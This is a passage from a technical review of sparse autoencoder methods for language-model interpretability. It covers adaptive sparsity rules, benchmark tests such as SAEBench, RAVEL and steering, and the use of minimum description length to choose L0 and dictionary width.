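When the directions are nearly perpendicular, the second sum is small, so the norm of the strengths is close to the norm of the activation, $\|x\|$. The rule sorts the latents from strongest to weakest and keeps the top ones, choosing how many so that their combined norm is as close as possible to $\|x\|$.

For example, suppose that four perpendicular features have strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The activation's squared norm is $16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30$, so its norm is about 5.48. The norm is 4 with one latent kept, 5 with two, 5.39 with three and 5.48 with four. The rule correctly gives four, even if other latents have spurious values of 0.3.

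Small overlaps between the directions can make the rule keep the wrong number of latents. If every pair of the four directions has a cosine of 0.05, the second sum adds 3.5 to the squared norm, and the four correct latents fall short of the target. Each spurious latent contributes only $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so the rule would add about 39 of them to make up the difference. If every cosine is −0.05 instead, the activation's norm is about 5.15, and the rule keeps only two latents. These examples assume that the encoder still recovers the four strengths correctly. Overlaps with random signs would partly cancel, but the overlaps between related features may well have the same sign.

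Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but it gives little assurance for a real dictionary. Write $\varepsilon$ for the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions, and $m$ for its width. The theorem places the squared norm of the strengths between

$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{1 + \varepsilon(m-1)} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\|x\|^2}{1 - \varepsilon(m-1)}.$$

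The upper limit holds only if $\varepsilon$ is less than $1/(m-1)$. Their GPT-2 dictionaries have 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.00008, but no set of that many directions in that space can have a coherence below about 0.035. The same proof gives a tighter bound if $m$ is replaced by the number of active features, but the rule is supposed to find that number.

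Matching the norm also doesn't identify the correct dictionary. A lookup table could represent the example with a single latent that points along the whole activation and has a value of 5.48. A dictionary made of the coordinate axes and their opposites also matches the norm exactly, with up to 768 latents active. The norm of the same activation can therefore be matched with 1, 4 or several hundred active latents, depending on the dictionary learned in training.

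In practice, the norm rule left very many latents active. Lee and colleagues trained autoencoders on three middle layers of GPT-2 small and added a term to the loss, $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}(\|a\| - \|x\|)^2$, to bring the two norms closer. With their recommended weight of 1/32, between 2,037 and 2,104 latents were active on average, more than twice the number of dimensions. This was not much stricter than having no limit, since only about 2,950 latents had positive values when they let TopK keep up to 8,192.

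The count also depended on the weight, as the results for layer 6 show:

| Weight $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}$ | Average active latents | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.0002 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.0002 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |

At the lowest weight, the error was about five times that of a TopK autoencoder with only 256 active latents. Lee and colleagues emphasise that AFA had the lowest error of any method on two of the three layers, but those errors were all close to zero, as expected with so many active latents, and TopK had almost the same error with 1,024.

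Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object to both the additional setting and an L0 far above what researchers usually consider practical. The results support both objections. Lee and colleagues say they cannot explain why a weight of 1/32 works best. AFA would estimate a true count if the dictionary were already correct and its directions almost perpendicular. When AFA also has to learn the dictionary, the weight largely determines the count.

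A more direct rule would stop adding latents when little of the activation remains unexplained. Matching Pursuit autoencoders suit this rule because they add latents one at a time. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes that the user can change the number of steps after training and that each extra step improves the reconstruction. In the perpendicular example, the norm of the remainder falls from 5.48 to 3.74, 2.24, 1 and then 0 as each latent is added. Stopping once the norm is below 1.5 gives three latents, and a threshold of 0.5 gives four. Each input would get its own count, but the user would have to choose the acceptable error.

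### Fixing the total activity

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither $k$ nor a sparsity penalty. It uses sparsemax, a function that subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every latent's score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is set for each input so that the remaining values add up to 1.

For instance, if the scores are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, $\tau$ is about 0.57. The first three latents keep values of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23, and the fourth becomes zero. More latents are active when several scores are similar than when one score dominates. In an illustration, this method used six latents for complex images and two for simple ones.

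The count also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all four by 5 leaves two latents active, and multiplying them by 10 leaves one. Training adjusts this scale to reduce reconstruction error, so the user doesn't have to choose it. The resulting count can still be wrong, because reconstruction error is not a reliable guide to the number of features.

Requiring the values to add up to 1 can itself cause miscounting. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular features that always have strength 1 when present. For a single latent with a value of 1 to rebuild $f_1$ alone, its direction must equal $f_1$, and the same applies to $f_2$. When both features are present, the two latents must share a total of 1, so they can supply only half of each feature. The autoencoder can avoid this by doubling the lengths of both directions and adding a latent whose direction is zero, which takes the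 remaining value of 1/2 when only one feature is present. Two latents are then active whether the input contains one feature or two.

Wang and colleagues report that their method has lower reconstruction error than TopK on GPT-2 small, for example 0.005 instead of 0.014 with 3,072 latents. However, their method's error rose to 0.038 at 6,144 latents and fell to 0.004 at 12,288, and TopK showed a similar pattern. A wider dictionary can always copy a narrower one, so something other than width must have affected these results. They also suggest using the number of active latents their method finds to set the sparsity of other designs. That number may be a useful starting point, but it is not an estimate of the true L0 because it partly reflects the fixed total.

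### Learning a count within a budget

SoftSAE uses a small extra network to predict the count from the activation. The network's output passes through a sigmoid function, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies this by a maximum, $k_{\max}$:

$$\hat{k}(x) = k_{\max} \cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(\text{MLP}(x)\big).$$

Ordinary TopK provides no gradient for training this network, because going from 40 latents to 41 adds a whole latent at once. For most of training, SoftSAE instead multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1. The weights for an input add up to $\hat{k}(x)$, which doesn't have to be a whole number. Near the end of training, it freezes the small network and switches to ordinary TopK, because otherwise many latents with tiny weights could still contribute to the reconstruction.

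To stop the network from always predicting a high count, Stępień and colleagues add the penalty

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\Big(1 + e^{\beta(\bar{k} - k)}\Big),$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average predicted count and $k$ is the average the user wants. With their setting of $\beta = 5$, the penalty is about 0.001 when the average is one latent below the target, 0.14 at the target and 1 when it is one latent above.

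The user therefore still chooses the average number of active latents, and the trained autoencoders' averages were close to the target. On Gemma 2 2B, targets of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 led to averages of about 18, 37, 74, 153 and 302. The researchers also set $k_{\max}$ to $2k$, so no input could have more than twice the target number of active latents.

What SoftSAE learns is how to divide this budget. If the small network could predict any pattern of counts, the loss would be lowest when

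$$-\frac{\partial E_x}{\partial \hat{k}(x)} = \lambda S'(\bar{k})$$

for every input whose count is below the maximum. Here, $E_x$ is the reconstruction error on input $x$, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $S'$ is its slope. The left side is the error that one more latent would remove. The right side is the same for all inputs, so each input receives latents until another would save less than a common price. JumpReLU's penalty sets such a price directly, whereas in SoftSAE the price follows from the budget. An input can get a high count because it contains many features, but also because the dictionary represents it badly.

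The learned counts seem to follow the complexity of the input. Stępień and colleagues applied SoftSAE to CLIP, a model that represents images and text. SoftSAE used the fewest active latents for images of a single object, often a bird, on a plain background, and the most for images with several objects or with writing. For text, it used more when a sentence took more context and knowledge to understand.

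They also found that blurring, cropping or filling in parts of a high-count image to match its background lowered the count. Covering parts with black rectangles lowered it less, which they attribute to the sharp edges the rectangles add. So the count reflects visual detail, whether or not a person would call that detail a concept. These examples show that SoftSAE ranks inputs sensibly, but not that an input assigned 80 latents contains 80 features.

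SoftSAE's results against simpler designs were mixed. At a target L0 of 80 on Gemma 2 2B, it explained 87.4 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 88.2 percent for BatchTopK at nearly the same L0. Its absorption score was 0.093, better than BatchTopK's 0.116 but much worse than the 0.015 of a Matryoshka autoencoder. At a target of 320, SoftSAE had the lowest absorption of the four designs tested. Its absorption score fell from 0.299 at a target of 20 to 0.029 at 320, so the target affected absorption far more than the choice between SoftSAE and BatchTopK did. SoftSAE took about six hours to train, compared with two and a half for the other designs.

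Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, use an outside measure of complexity instead. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate 250,000 texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas. They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation at a text's last token. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. If $c$ is the predicted complexity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the count is

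$$k(x) = k_{\min} + (k_{\max} - k_{\min}) \cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(s(c - 0.5)\big).$$

The user chooses the minimum, the maximum and the steepness $s$. With the stated limits of 20 and 320, a text of medium complexity gets 170 latents because that is the midpoint. In one illustration on Pythia-160M, the count ranged from 103 for simple texts to 394 for complex ones, so the researchers must have used a higher maximum there.

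Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK has lower reconstruction error than seven other designs at the same average sparsity. This suggests that complexity is useful for deciding how many active latents each input gets. It is weak evidence about the number of features, because the difficulty of a whole text may not match how much the model represents at its last token. AdaptiveK avoids training a separate autoencoder for each value of $k$, but the user must choose a range in advance.

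### Adding a penalty to TopK

A less ambitious approach is to keep $k$ fixed and try to make its exact value matter less. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) apply a sparsity penalty to the latents' values before TopK selects the largest. They test two versions of the penalty on image models.

The first penalises the values of latents that TopK leaves out, which pushes the value of a latent towards zero unless it is large enough for TopK to select. The second penalises the ratio of the sum of the values to their norm. The square of this ratio measures the effective number of active latents. Four equal values give $4^2/4 = 4$, while values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give $10^2/30$, or about 3.3. So an autoencoder can keep 64 latents on every input but rely mainly on a few of them for some inputs.

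Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects at least once in the current batch. Otherwise, the penalties would constantly push rarely firing latents towards zero, with nothing to counteract them. In one CLIP experiment, removing this restriction from the first penalty increased the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514, out of 8,192.

The researchers measured how similar the images that activate each latent are to one another. The first penalty raised the average similarity score from 0.346 to 0.474 on one image classifier with $k$ at 32, without worsening the reconstruction. On another model, SigLIP2, the same penalty raised the score only from 0.586 to 0.594.

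These penalties don't determine $k$. Jacquier and colleagues trained at 32, 64 and 128, and chose the penalty's weight separately for each configuration. On the image classifier, the score at $k = 64$ with the first penalty was 0.309, still below the 0.346 of an ordinary autoencoder at $k = 32$. The higher scores at low $k$ don't show that 32 is closer to the true count, because the measure rewards latents that respond to very similar images, and the entries of a lookup table would do that too.

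The benefit is clearer when the user changes $k$ after training. An ordinary TopK autoencoder reconstructs less well if it keeps more latents than it was trained with. With either penalty, the error barely changed, and the second penalty also reduced the extra error from keeping fewer latents. A user could therefore adjust $k$ more safely without retraining, although the dictionary would still depend on the value used in training.

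### Limiting the entries used across a dataset

The same idea can apply to the width of the dictionary. Instead of fixing the width, one can start with more entries than necessary and penalise each entry that the data use at all. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, minimise

$$\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{i,t} |a_{it}| + \lambda_2 \sum_i \max_t |a_{it}|,$$

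where $a_{it}$ is the value of entry $i$ on input $t$. The middle term is the usual L1 penalty. The last term charges each entry only for its largest value anywhere in the dataset. An entry that reaches 0.5 on one input costs the same as one that reaches 0.5 on a thousand. Sharing the work between two such entries would double the cost, so the penalty favours reusing one entry and leaving the other silent.

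The researchers derive the penalties from assumptions about how often entries should be active and how large their values should be. Their theory gives $\lambda_2 = 1$ and, in their experiment, $\lambda_1 = 1.31$. These are very close to the best values found by a search over many settings, $\lambda_2 = 1.01$ and $\lambda_1 = 1.33$, but the argument has two weaknesses. First, they estimate $\lambda_1$ partly from the values $a_{it}$, which depend on the dictionary. Second, the limit they take to obtain the last term gives a ceiling on each entry's largest value. A ceiling wouldn't push an unnecessary entry towards zero, so $\lambda_2 = 1$ doesn't follow from the derivation.

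Zhao and colleagues tested the method on greyscale image patches of 64 pixels, using a dictionary of 128 entries. The added penalty reduced the reconstruction error on one dataset from 0.112 to 0.099 and concentrated activity on fewer entries. They report that the method used less than a tenth of the available entries.

This would let training determine the width, but the result would depend on $\lambda_2$ and the amount of data. Each entry incurs the last penalty once but reduces the error on every input where its feature occurs. With ten times as much data, a feature could be a tenth as common and still reduce the total error enough to keep its own entry. A value of $\lambda_2$ that noticeably limits a dictionary trained on 20,000 image patches might have almost no effect on one trained on billions of language-model activations. Raising $\lambda_2$ would remove entries for rare features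 first, and the remaining latents could then begin to hedge.

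## Do practical tests point to one best setting?

Practical tests of how useful the latents are do not agree on one best setting, even for one layer of one model. Some scores improve as L0 falls, while others are highest at an L0 above 400. A wider dictionary also raises some scores and lowers others.

The broadest comparison, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), applied eight tests to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Its main results are for autoencoders trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

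### Detecting a concept

In sparse probing, researchers find the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without some property, then train a simple classifier on those latents alone.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran 113 such tasks with Gemma Scope autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a text with the property higher than one without it. At any width, a higher L0 gave better classifiers. Width made little difference, though narrower dictionaries did slightly better.

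This puts the best L0 near or above the top of the range that Gemma Scope offers, but doesn't give a specific value. Like other sparse probing scores, AUC may stay high even when latents fire too often.

Karvonen and colleagues used 35 tasks and focused on the single best latent for each. A moderate L0 was sometimes best, but the highest scores came from autoencoders with an L1 penalty, 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. The scores fell within a narrow range, so it was hard to distinguish between widths or sparsity levels.

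For anyone who only needs a detector, the choice of setting may not matter much, because ordinary classifiers did better than those built on latents. Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier directly on the activations and kept whichever did best on validation data. When they added classifiers built on latents to the options, they selected one of these on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. Scarce data and unbalanced classes did not change the conclusion.

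### Describing a latent

Automated interpretability scores measure how easily a language model can describe what a latent responds to. The model writes a description from examples, then uses it to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Four of the passages do activate it, and the other ten are chosen at random. The score is the share of correct predictions, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 71 percent if none of the random passages activated the latent.

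Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often helped, and that wider dictionaries scored better in every design. Both trends may occur because the average latent fires less often, and a latent that fires rarely, on a narrow pattern, is probably easier to describe. In a dictionary of $m$ latents, the average latent fires on a fraction L0$/m$ of tokens. With 16,384 latents, raising L0 from 20 to 640 increases that fraction from 0.12 to 3.9 percent. Quadrupling the width at the same L0 divides the fraction by four.

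A lookup table would score well too, so a good score is weak evidence that the latents are right. Karvonen and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained language model with random weights, and these scored only slightly worse than those trained on the finished model.

### Changing what the model does

Other tests measure the effects of changing the latents. RAVEL, for example, measures how well one fact can be changed without changing related facts. The tester copies the values of selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French. The score averages success at the intended change and success at avoiding unintended ones.

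Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The tester switches off the latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much this improves the classifier's predictions of profession on balanced data. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. The tester switches off the latents for one class and compares the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others.

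RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at an L0 above 400, which surprised Karvonen and colleagues. They suspect that a lower L0 forces several concepts into one latent, so changing one concept disturbs the others. This explanation agrees with the mixing seen in synthetic data. However, some of the best scores on SCR, which is closely related to TPP, came at a moderate L0.

Width had mixed effects. In most designs, SCR and absorption got worse as the dictionary grew. SCR still fell when the researchers varied the number of latents used in the test from 5 to 500, so the fall does not seem to come only from a fixed number being a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Matryoshka autoencoders were the exception, improving on SCR with width and losing little on absorption. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which have up to a million latents, greater width improved reconstruction and descriptions but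 worsened SCR, TPP and absorption.

### Do latents that are easier to describe steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same setting makes latents both easy to describe and good for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five designs at L0 values of about 50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820. All the dictionaries had 16,000 latents, so the study did not test the effect of dictionary size.

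The steering test added a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while the model generated an answer. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2, separately for presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

Across all 90 autoencoders, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30. On this measure, Kendall's $\tau$, that means the two scores put a pair of autoencoders in the same order about 65 percent of the time. The link depended on L0:

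| L0 | Correlation between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

With just 15 autoencoders at each L0, only the value at 50 is clearly different from zero. Still, interpretability seems to be a poor guide to steering once L0 is in the hundreds.

The correlations in the table average 0.17, while the overall correlation of 0.30 implies about 0.32 for pairs with different L0 values. Changing L0 therefore probably tends to move both scores in the same direction. Since a lower L0 often makes latents easier to describe, it may also improve steering, in contrast to its effect on RAVEL. This evidence is weak because the pairs also mix models and designs, and it doesn't identify the best L0 for steering.

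Choosing good latents within an autoencoder improved steering considerably. Wang and colleagues selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about the next token, and this raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328.

They also report that the link with interpretability disappears after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07. However, that correlation is between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the final steering score. If selection doubled every autoencoder's score, the percentage gain would be unrelated to interpretability, but the more interpretable autoencoders would still steer better.

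### Latents that match a feature but never detect it

A latent that fails to detect a feature can still be useful for steering towards it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a small network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions, some of them as pairs pointing in opposite directions. A latent aligned with one feature in such a pair also matches the other perfectly if the comparison ignores the sign. The latent never fires when that other feature is present, so switching it off has no effect, but subtracting its direction steers the network towards the feature. Five pairs behaved this way.

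In the same experiments, TopK autoencoders with 128 latents recovered fewer of the 22 features as L0 rose. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring sign. The autoencoders recovered every feature at an L0 of 4, 53 percent at 6, 23 percent at 9 and 11 percent at 13, although their reconstruction error fell at every step. Only about one feature was active on an average input, so all four settings were above the true L0, and the closest one recovered the most features.

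In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched features had a latent that never fired when the feature was present, compared with 17 in a degraded one. These figures compare good and bad training, so they don't show which L0 produces the most latents with causal effects.

### The tests side by side

Most of these tests have results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the table below, the best L0 values come from Karvonen and colleagues. The scores come from Chanin, who ran each test five times on two Gemma Scope autoencoders. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise.

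| Test | L0 with the best scores | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Low | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Moderate, or above 200 with an L1 penalty | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | Moderate | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | Above 400 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| RAVEL | Above 400 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.004 |

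The narrower dictionary did better on three tests and the wider one on two. Each score is an average of five runs, so the real thresholds are a little over a third of those listed, and all five differences exceed them. Which dictionary is better therefore depends on the test, and rerunning the tests would probably not change that.

It is less certain that width is the cause, because the comparison involves only one trained autoencoder at each width, and the two may also differ in L0. The sparse probing result also depends on the tasks. On the 113 tasks collected by Kantamneni and colleagues, the best single latent had an accuracy of 0.763 in both dictionaries, which supports their finding that width hardly matters for sparse probing.

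Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no L0 is best for everything and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also warn against combining the tests into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. The same objection applies to the compromise, since a user who cared mainly about RAVEL would choose a much higher L0. The suggested range is also below the 200 to 250 that decoder similarity indicates for this layer.

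### Noise from training

Rerunning a test on the same autoencoder doesn't show how much retraining would change the result. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times each, with different random seeds. Of 34 scores, only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction or the share of latents in use. On nine scores, including single-latent probing and SCR with 10 latents, a different variant did best with each seed.

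The variants differed only in how many nested portions of the dictionary each training step used, a much smaller change than raising L0 from 20 to 640. When Chanin compared four autoencoders that differed more, in design and in L0, the rankings from different scores agreed more closely. The average correlation between two rankings was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants.

Noise is therefore unlikely to explain why descriptions get worse and RAVEL scores improve over a wide range of L0. But most of these tests are probably too noisy to show whether an L0 of 80 or 100 is better from a single training run at each. Karvonen and colleagues so advise testing a new method at several L0 values, to avoid mistaking a chance result or an effect of sparsity for an improvement.

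### Different purposes or poor tests?

The tests may disagree because the right setting depends on the purpose. They examine different parts of an autoencoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope autoencoder so that its latents no longer had their own directions. Sparse probing scores barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and description scores stayed at 0.790, because both tests use only the encoder. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Steering depends on the decoder and building a detector does not, so there is no reason to expect the same L0 to suit both.

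The other explanation is that a correct dictionary exists and the tests are poor measures of it. There is good evidence that SCR and TPP are poor measures. Chanin found that, on synthetic data, SCR ranked a ground-truth autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP scores with 10 latents had almost no correlation with how well the decoder matched the true directions. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the tests switched off 500 latents, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends against using either test. Without TPP, the case for an L0 above 400 rests mainly on RAVEL, which needs a real language model and so can't be checked against known features.

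Tests that rely on labels have a further weakness, because people choose the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The latent's score therefore depends on whether the tester meant the English phrase or the general concept. A contributor to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that autoencoders may capture the model's own concepts and not the ones people want. The contributor also objects to using one layer for every task, since a model may represent a concept with a few features at some other layer.

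The two explanations are compatible. In Chanin's synthetic tests, the best L0 for learning directions was not always the best for detecting features, even though a single set of features had generated the data. The ground-truth autoencoder had the highest possible score on both tasks, so the conflict came from errors in the trained autoencoders, which changed with L0. Similar disagreement on a language model is therefore not evidence against a single correct dictionary. But until a training method can find that dictionary, users have to choose L0 based on which errors they can tolerate.

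## How does minimum description length choose a dictionary?

Minimum description length measures sparsity, dictionary size and reconstruction error all in bits. If you wanted to send a large set of activations to someone else, you could send a dictionary once and then, for each activation, list the active latents and their values. The best dictionary makes the whole message shortest. A lower L0 shortens the message because there are fewer latents to list, but a wider dictionary lengthens it because identifying each active latent takes more bits.

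### Counting the bits

Picking one item out of $N$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 N$ bits, because each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Identifying one latent out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, and one out of 2,048 takes 11. If some items are more common than others, the sender can save bits by giving the common ones shorter codes. In the best possible code, the code for an item with probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits long. An item that occurs half the time takes 1 bit, and one that occurs once in a thousand times takes about 10.

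The receiver also needs the dictionary to make sense of the codes. Statisticians call this a two-part code, and its total length is

$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model}).$$

A model that is too simple makes the first part of the description short but the second part long, and one that is too elaborate does the opposite. Under this version of Occam's razor, adding a pattern to the model is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe.

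Researchers have applied this idea to autoencoders since the 1990s. *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (Hinton and Zemel, 1993) derives a training objective that minimises the information needed to describe both an autoencoder's code and its reconstruction error. *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length* (Zemel and Hinton, 1993) argues that most unsupervised learning algorithms of the time could be understood as ways to send inputs to a receiver using few bits.

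### Choosing a dictionary for images

Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, used description length to choose both numbers that a sparse autoencoder's trainer must set. They worked on small patches of greyscale images, and their total was

$$L = L(\text{errors}) + L(\text{coefficients}) + L(\text{dictionary}).$$

The message includes the errors, so the receiver can rebuild every pixel exactly even if the dictionary is poor. A poor dictionary only makes the description of the errors longer.

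For each patch, the sender first reports how many dictionary entries are active and then which ones. If 5 out of 256 entries are active, reporting the number takes 8 bits. There are about 8.8 billion possible sets of five, so identifying the set takes 33 more bits. Each active entry also needs one bit for its sign and a few for its size. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011), a longer version of the work, shows a typical patch for which identifying the active entries took more bits than giving their sizes.

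The cost of the dictionary depends on the amount of data. More patches allow a more accurate estimate of each entry, so it makes sense to send the entry more precisely. With $n$ patches, the researchers round each number in the dictionary to a multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 65,536 patches, that step is 1/256, and a number between −1 and 1 takes about 9 bits. An entry for a patch of 64 pixels then costs about 576 bits, so it is worth including if it saves an average of just 0.009 bits per patch. (The 2010 formula charges 16 bits per number in this case, which does not match the stated step. The 2011 version halves that term.)

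To set the sparsity, the procedure starts each patch with no active entries. It computes how activating each entry would change the message length, then activates the one that shortens the message most. It repeats this until no addition shortens the message. Each patch therefore gets its own number of active entries, and the user does not choose $k$.

A simplified case shows how this relates to the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$. Suppose the errors are Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, as some earlier work on image denoising assumed. Apart from a constant, describing an error vector $e$ then takes $\|e\|^2/(2\sigma^2\ln 2)$ bits. Activating an entry with coefficient $a$ reduces the squared error by $a^2$. If reporting the entry costs $b$ bits, it shortens the message when

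$$a^2 > 2\ln 2\;\sigma^2 b.$$

With $b = 12$, the coefficient must exceed about $4.1\sigma$. The right-hand side plays the same role as $\lambda$, the penalty in squared error for each active latent. Description length therefore gives a value for $\lambda$, but only if $\sigma$ is known. Ramírez and Sapiro could estimate the noise in an image from the image itself, but there is no obvious equivalent for a language model's activations.

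Description length also determines the size of the dictionary. The 2010 procedure starts with a large dictionary and removes entries that make the average description longer. For one photograph, it reduced 512 entries to 200. The 2011 paper also gives a method that starts with an empty dictionary. This method adds an entry in the direction that accounts for most of the remaining error, retrains the dictionary, and repeats until the total length no longer falls.

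A general dictionary of 250 entries compressed images to an average of 4.1 bits per pixel, from 8 in the originals. Ramírez and Sapiro also used the method to remove noise from four test images. Their better variant was never more than 0.6 decibels worse than K-SVD, which needs several hand-tuned settings.

The method was less decisive about the size of the dictionary. The researchers applied three searches to the same photograph of boats:

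| Search | Entries | Bits per pixel | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start large and remove entries | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 |
| Start empty and add entries | 34 | 5.19 | 800 |
| Start empty, with brief retraining after each addition | 20 | 5.22 | 150 |

The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many entries as the smallest, but its description is less than 2 percent shorter. That difference of 0.09 bits per pixel would still add up to about 23,600 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. A researcher who ran only the second search would have stopped at 34 entries and missed the much larger dictionary that gave a shorter description. The selected size therefore depends on how thoroughly the researcher searches as well as on the data.

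### The "bounce" at the true number of factors

The photographs have no known correct dictionary, so these experiments can't show whether the shortest description recovers the true features. Bricken and others at the AI company Anthropic tested this on synthetic data. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, they suggested that features could be defined as "the simplest factorization of the activations". They wanted to know how many entries a dictionary needs in order to include every feature without splitting any of them into several parts.

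They write the activations as $A = SD$, where $D$ is the dictionary and each row of $S$ gives the values of the dictionary entries on one input. To estimate how much information the two matrices contain, they sort the numbers in each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins. A number takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits if its bin contains a share $p$ of the numbers in its matrix. They add up the bits for all the numbers in both matrices to get the total information.

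Zeros therefore need few bits when they are common. If 95 percent of the numbers in $S$ are zero and the zeros have their own bin, each zero needs only about 0.07 bits, while each number in the other bins needs at least 4.3 bits. A larger dictionary adds numbers to $D$ but may allow fewer nonzero numbers in $S$, so the total number of bits can go up or down.

The researchers created the synthetic data by taking vectors with a fixed number of nonzero entries and projecting them randomly into 32 dimensions. They then learned dictionaries of various sizes with various L1 penalties, using a standard dictionary-learning algorithm instead of an autoencoder. They plotted each dictionary's reconstruction error against its total information.

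The curve "bounced" when the size of the dictionary matched the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that size gave the best available combinations of error and information, and their learned directions scored highest for similarity to the true ones. This is probably because each new entry captures another factor until none are left, after which more entries add information without reducing the error much.

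Total information therefore identified the width, while decoder similarity gives only the best L0 for a given width. But the test was easy, since there were only 32 dimensions and the researchers describe no correlations between the factors. Related features can cause hedging and absorption, which might move or hide the bounce.

Anthropic presented the work as preliminary, comparable to a few minutes of discussion at a lab meeting, and expected the definition of total information to change. The researchers thought finding a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist.

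### Five steps for choosing an autoencoder

Ayonrinde and colleagues adapted the principle to sparse autoencoders with two simplifications. First, the sender doesn't transmit the reconstruction errors, which only have to stay within a chosen tolerance, $\varepsilon$. Second, they don't count the bits needed to send the decoder, because the sender transmits it once but has to report the latents for every activation. For a typical GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents in 768 dimensions, sending the decoder at 7 bits per number takes about 134 million bits, or only 0.13 bits per activation over a billion activations.

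Their method has five steps:

1. Choose the tolerance. This can be a limit on the reconstruction error or on the language model's own prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.
2. Train a set of autoencoders, with different widths and L0 values, that meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latents' values more and more coarsely, and stop before the extra error exceeds the tolerance. This gives the number of bits needed for each value.
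4. Calculate the description length from how often each latent takes each rounded value.
5. Select the autoencoder with the shortest description.

Without the tolerance on reconstruction error, an autoencoder with no active latents would have the shortest message. Among autoencoders that reconstruct equally well, a lower L0 usually requires a wider dictionary, so sparsity trades off against dictionary size.

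The fourth step uses entropy, which is the average number of bits per input under the best possible code. If $p_i(v)$ is the share of inputs on which latent $i$ has the rounded value $v$, including zero, the total is

$$H = -\sum_i \sum_v p_i(v)\log_2 p_i(v).$$

This sum describes each latent separately, so the code can't exploit any relation between latents.

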